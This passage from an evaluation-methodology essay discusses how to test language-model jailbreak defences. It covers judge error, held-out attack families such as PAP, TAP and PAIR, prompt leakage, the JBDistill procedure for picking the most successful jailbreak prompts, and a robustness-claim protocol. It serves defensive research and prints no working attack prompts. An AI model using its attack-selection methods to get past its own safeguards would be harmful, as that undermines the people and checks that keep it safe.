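| Difficulty understanding altered text | sometimes answers | gives an irrelevant reply | gives an irrelevant reply |

A researcher testing a defence would compare these responses with and without it. If the defence lowered ASR but also made the model refuse harmless requests inside jailbreak prompts, it would probably be detecting the jailbreaks rather than harmful requests.

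The pairing does not remove judge error. On a set of human-labelled answers, the benchmark's judges called 37.9% of safe answers unsafe and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. At those error rates, a model that never gave an unsafe answer would still have about 38% of its answers called unsafe, twice the average that Maple and colleagues measured under attack. The judges must therefore have called safe answers unsafe less often in the benchmark, so these error rates can't be used to correct its results. Maple and colleagues add that answers to jailbreaks are harder to judge than answers to plain requests, so the errors may not cancel out within each pair.

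### When a new attack is not really new

An attack family that researchers leave out of training may still share tactics with the families they include, as Dabas and colleagues' study of jailbreak skills suggests. Of the four attacks held out of RPO's tuning, TAP is closely related to PAIR and AutoDAN to hand-written templates, both of which the tuning included. Only the other two were clearly from new families.

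Grouping attacks by how they work gives a stricter test than grouping them by name. MLCommons sorts single-turn jailbreaks into 17 mechanisms within eight categories, and assigns each attack to its main mechanism. A developer could hold out one whole category at a time for testing. The held-out attacks would still overlap somewhat with the rest, because one prompt can combine several mechanisms.

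The models used to write attack prompts also need to be independent of the models being tested. After running their benchmark, Maple and colleagues discovered that a version of Qwen2.5-7B had helped to write the prompts for one attack and was also one of the eight models tested. This could have made Qwen look less resilient than it was, although they calculated that removing the attack would not have changed its grade.

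Developers can train models on published attack prompts, so a later model may do well on those prompts without resisting similar ones. MLCommons keeps its attack prompts secret for this reason and lets authorised reviewers inspect them, but other researchers can't check or repeat the tests.

A renewable benchmark deals with leaks by replacing its prompts. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, describe a way to do this called JBDistill. The single-turn version has three steps:

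1. Run four existing attacks, including PAP and TAP, on 200 harmful requests against four small open models.
2. Try every resulting prompt on all four models.
3. Keep the 500 prompts that jailbreak the most models, choosing at random between ties.

When prompts leak, the developers can rerun the process, with newer attacks and models if they wish. The finished prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on ten models not used to write or choose them, compared with 53.1% for prompts picked at random from the same pool. Zhang and colleagues then built a second benchmark with none of the first one's prompts. The two benchmarks ranked the ten models similarly, with only about four of the 45 pairs in a different order.

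However, renewing the prompts does not necessarily add new attack families. If JBDistill keeps using PAP and TAP, a defence trained on those attacks will still have an advantage after every renewal. The process also sends the same prompts to every model, so it doesn't show how a defence would cope with an attacker who adapts to it, and it doesn't measure over-refusal.

### A protocol for claiming general robustness

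No single test can deal with all these problems. The steps below each rule out a different explanation for a good result.

| Step | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| State the claim in advance, with the attacker's access, number of attempts and computing budget | Choosing the budget at which the defence looks best |
| Hold out whole attack families, grouped by mechanism | Success against close relatives of the training attacks |
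| Set a cut-off date for the model and the defence, and include attacks published later | Training on the test prompts, or designing the defence around them |
| Run every attack without the defence, and keep those that succeed often enough to leave room for a fall | Credit for stopping attacks that never worked |
| Compare the defence with a control that only makes the model more cautious | Mistaking general caution for the effect of the defence's special design |
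| Run automated attacks afresh on the defended system, then let skilled people attack it | Protection that works only against old prompts or weak attackers |
| Have people check the judge's decisions for each attack, with and without the defence | Differences caused by the judge |
| Give a result and an interval for each attack | Lucky samples, and averages that hide a failure |
| Test ordinary questions, harmless questions that sound dangerous, and harmless requests inside the same attacks | Robustness that comes from refusing too much |

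A defence may have less room to lower an attack's ASR than the ASR suggests. In the MLCommons results, attacks that encode or slightly alter a request produced unsafe answers 12% to 15% of the time, compared with 11% for plain requests. A defence that completely removed the effect of these attacks would have lowered the rate by only 1 to 4 percentage points. Role-play and template attacks, at 35.7%, would have given a much better test.

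The caution control depends on the type of defence. For a system prompt, it could be a cautious sentence that doesn't mention persuasion, which Zeng and colleagues' experiment lacked. For a trained model, it could be a copy trained only to refuse plain harmful requests. If the control protects the model just as well, the defence may still be useful, but its protection can't be attributed to its special design, and that design gives no reason to expect it to work on new attacks.

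The number of test requests limits how strong a claim can be. Zeng and colleagues used 50 requests, so even where no attack succeeded, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate was 7%. To lower that limit to 1%, a developer would need about 370 requests with no successful attacks, assuming that the requests are independent.

The number of attack families tested also limits how strongly developers can claim general robustness, however many requests they test. Suppose a defence stops all six families that its developers held out. If those six were a random sample of all families, the defence could still fail against up to 46% of the others (95% confidence interval). With 20 families, the figure would be 17%. A defence that stopped all 17 mechanisms in the MLCommons taxonomy could still fail against up to about 20% of new ones, even if the new mechanisms resembled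 the old. The true risk is probably higher, because attackers choose new methods that get past existing defences.
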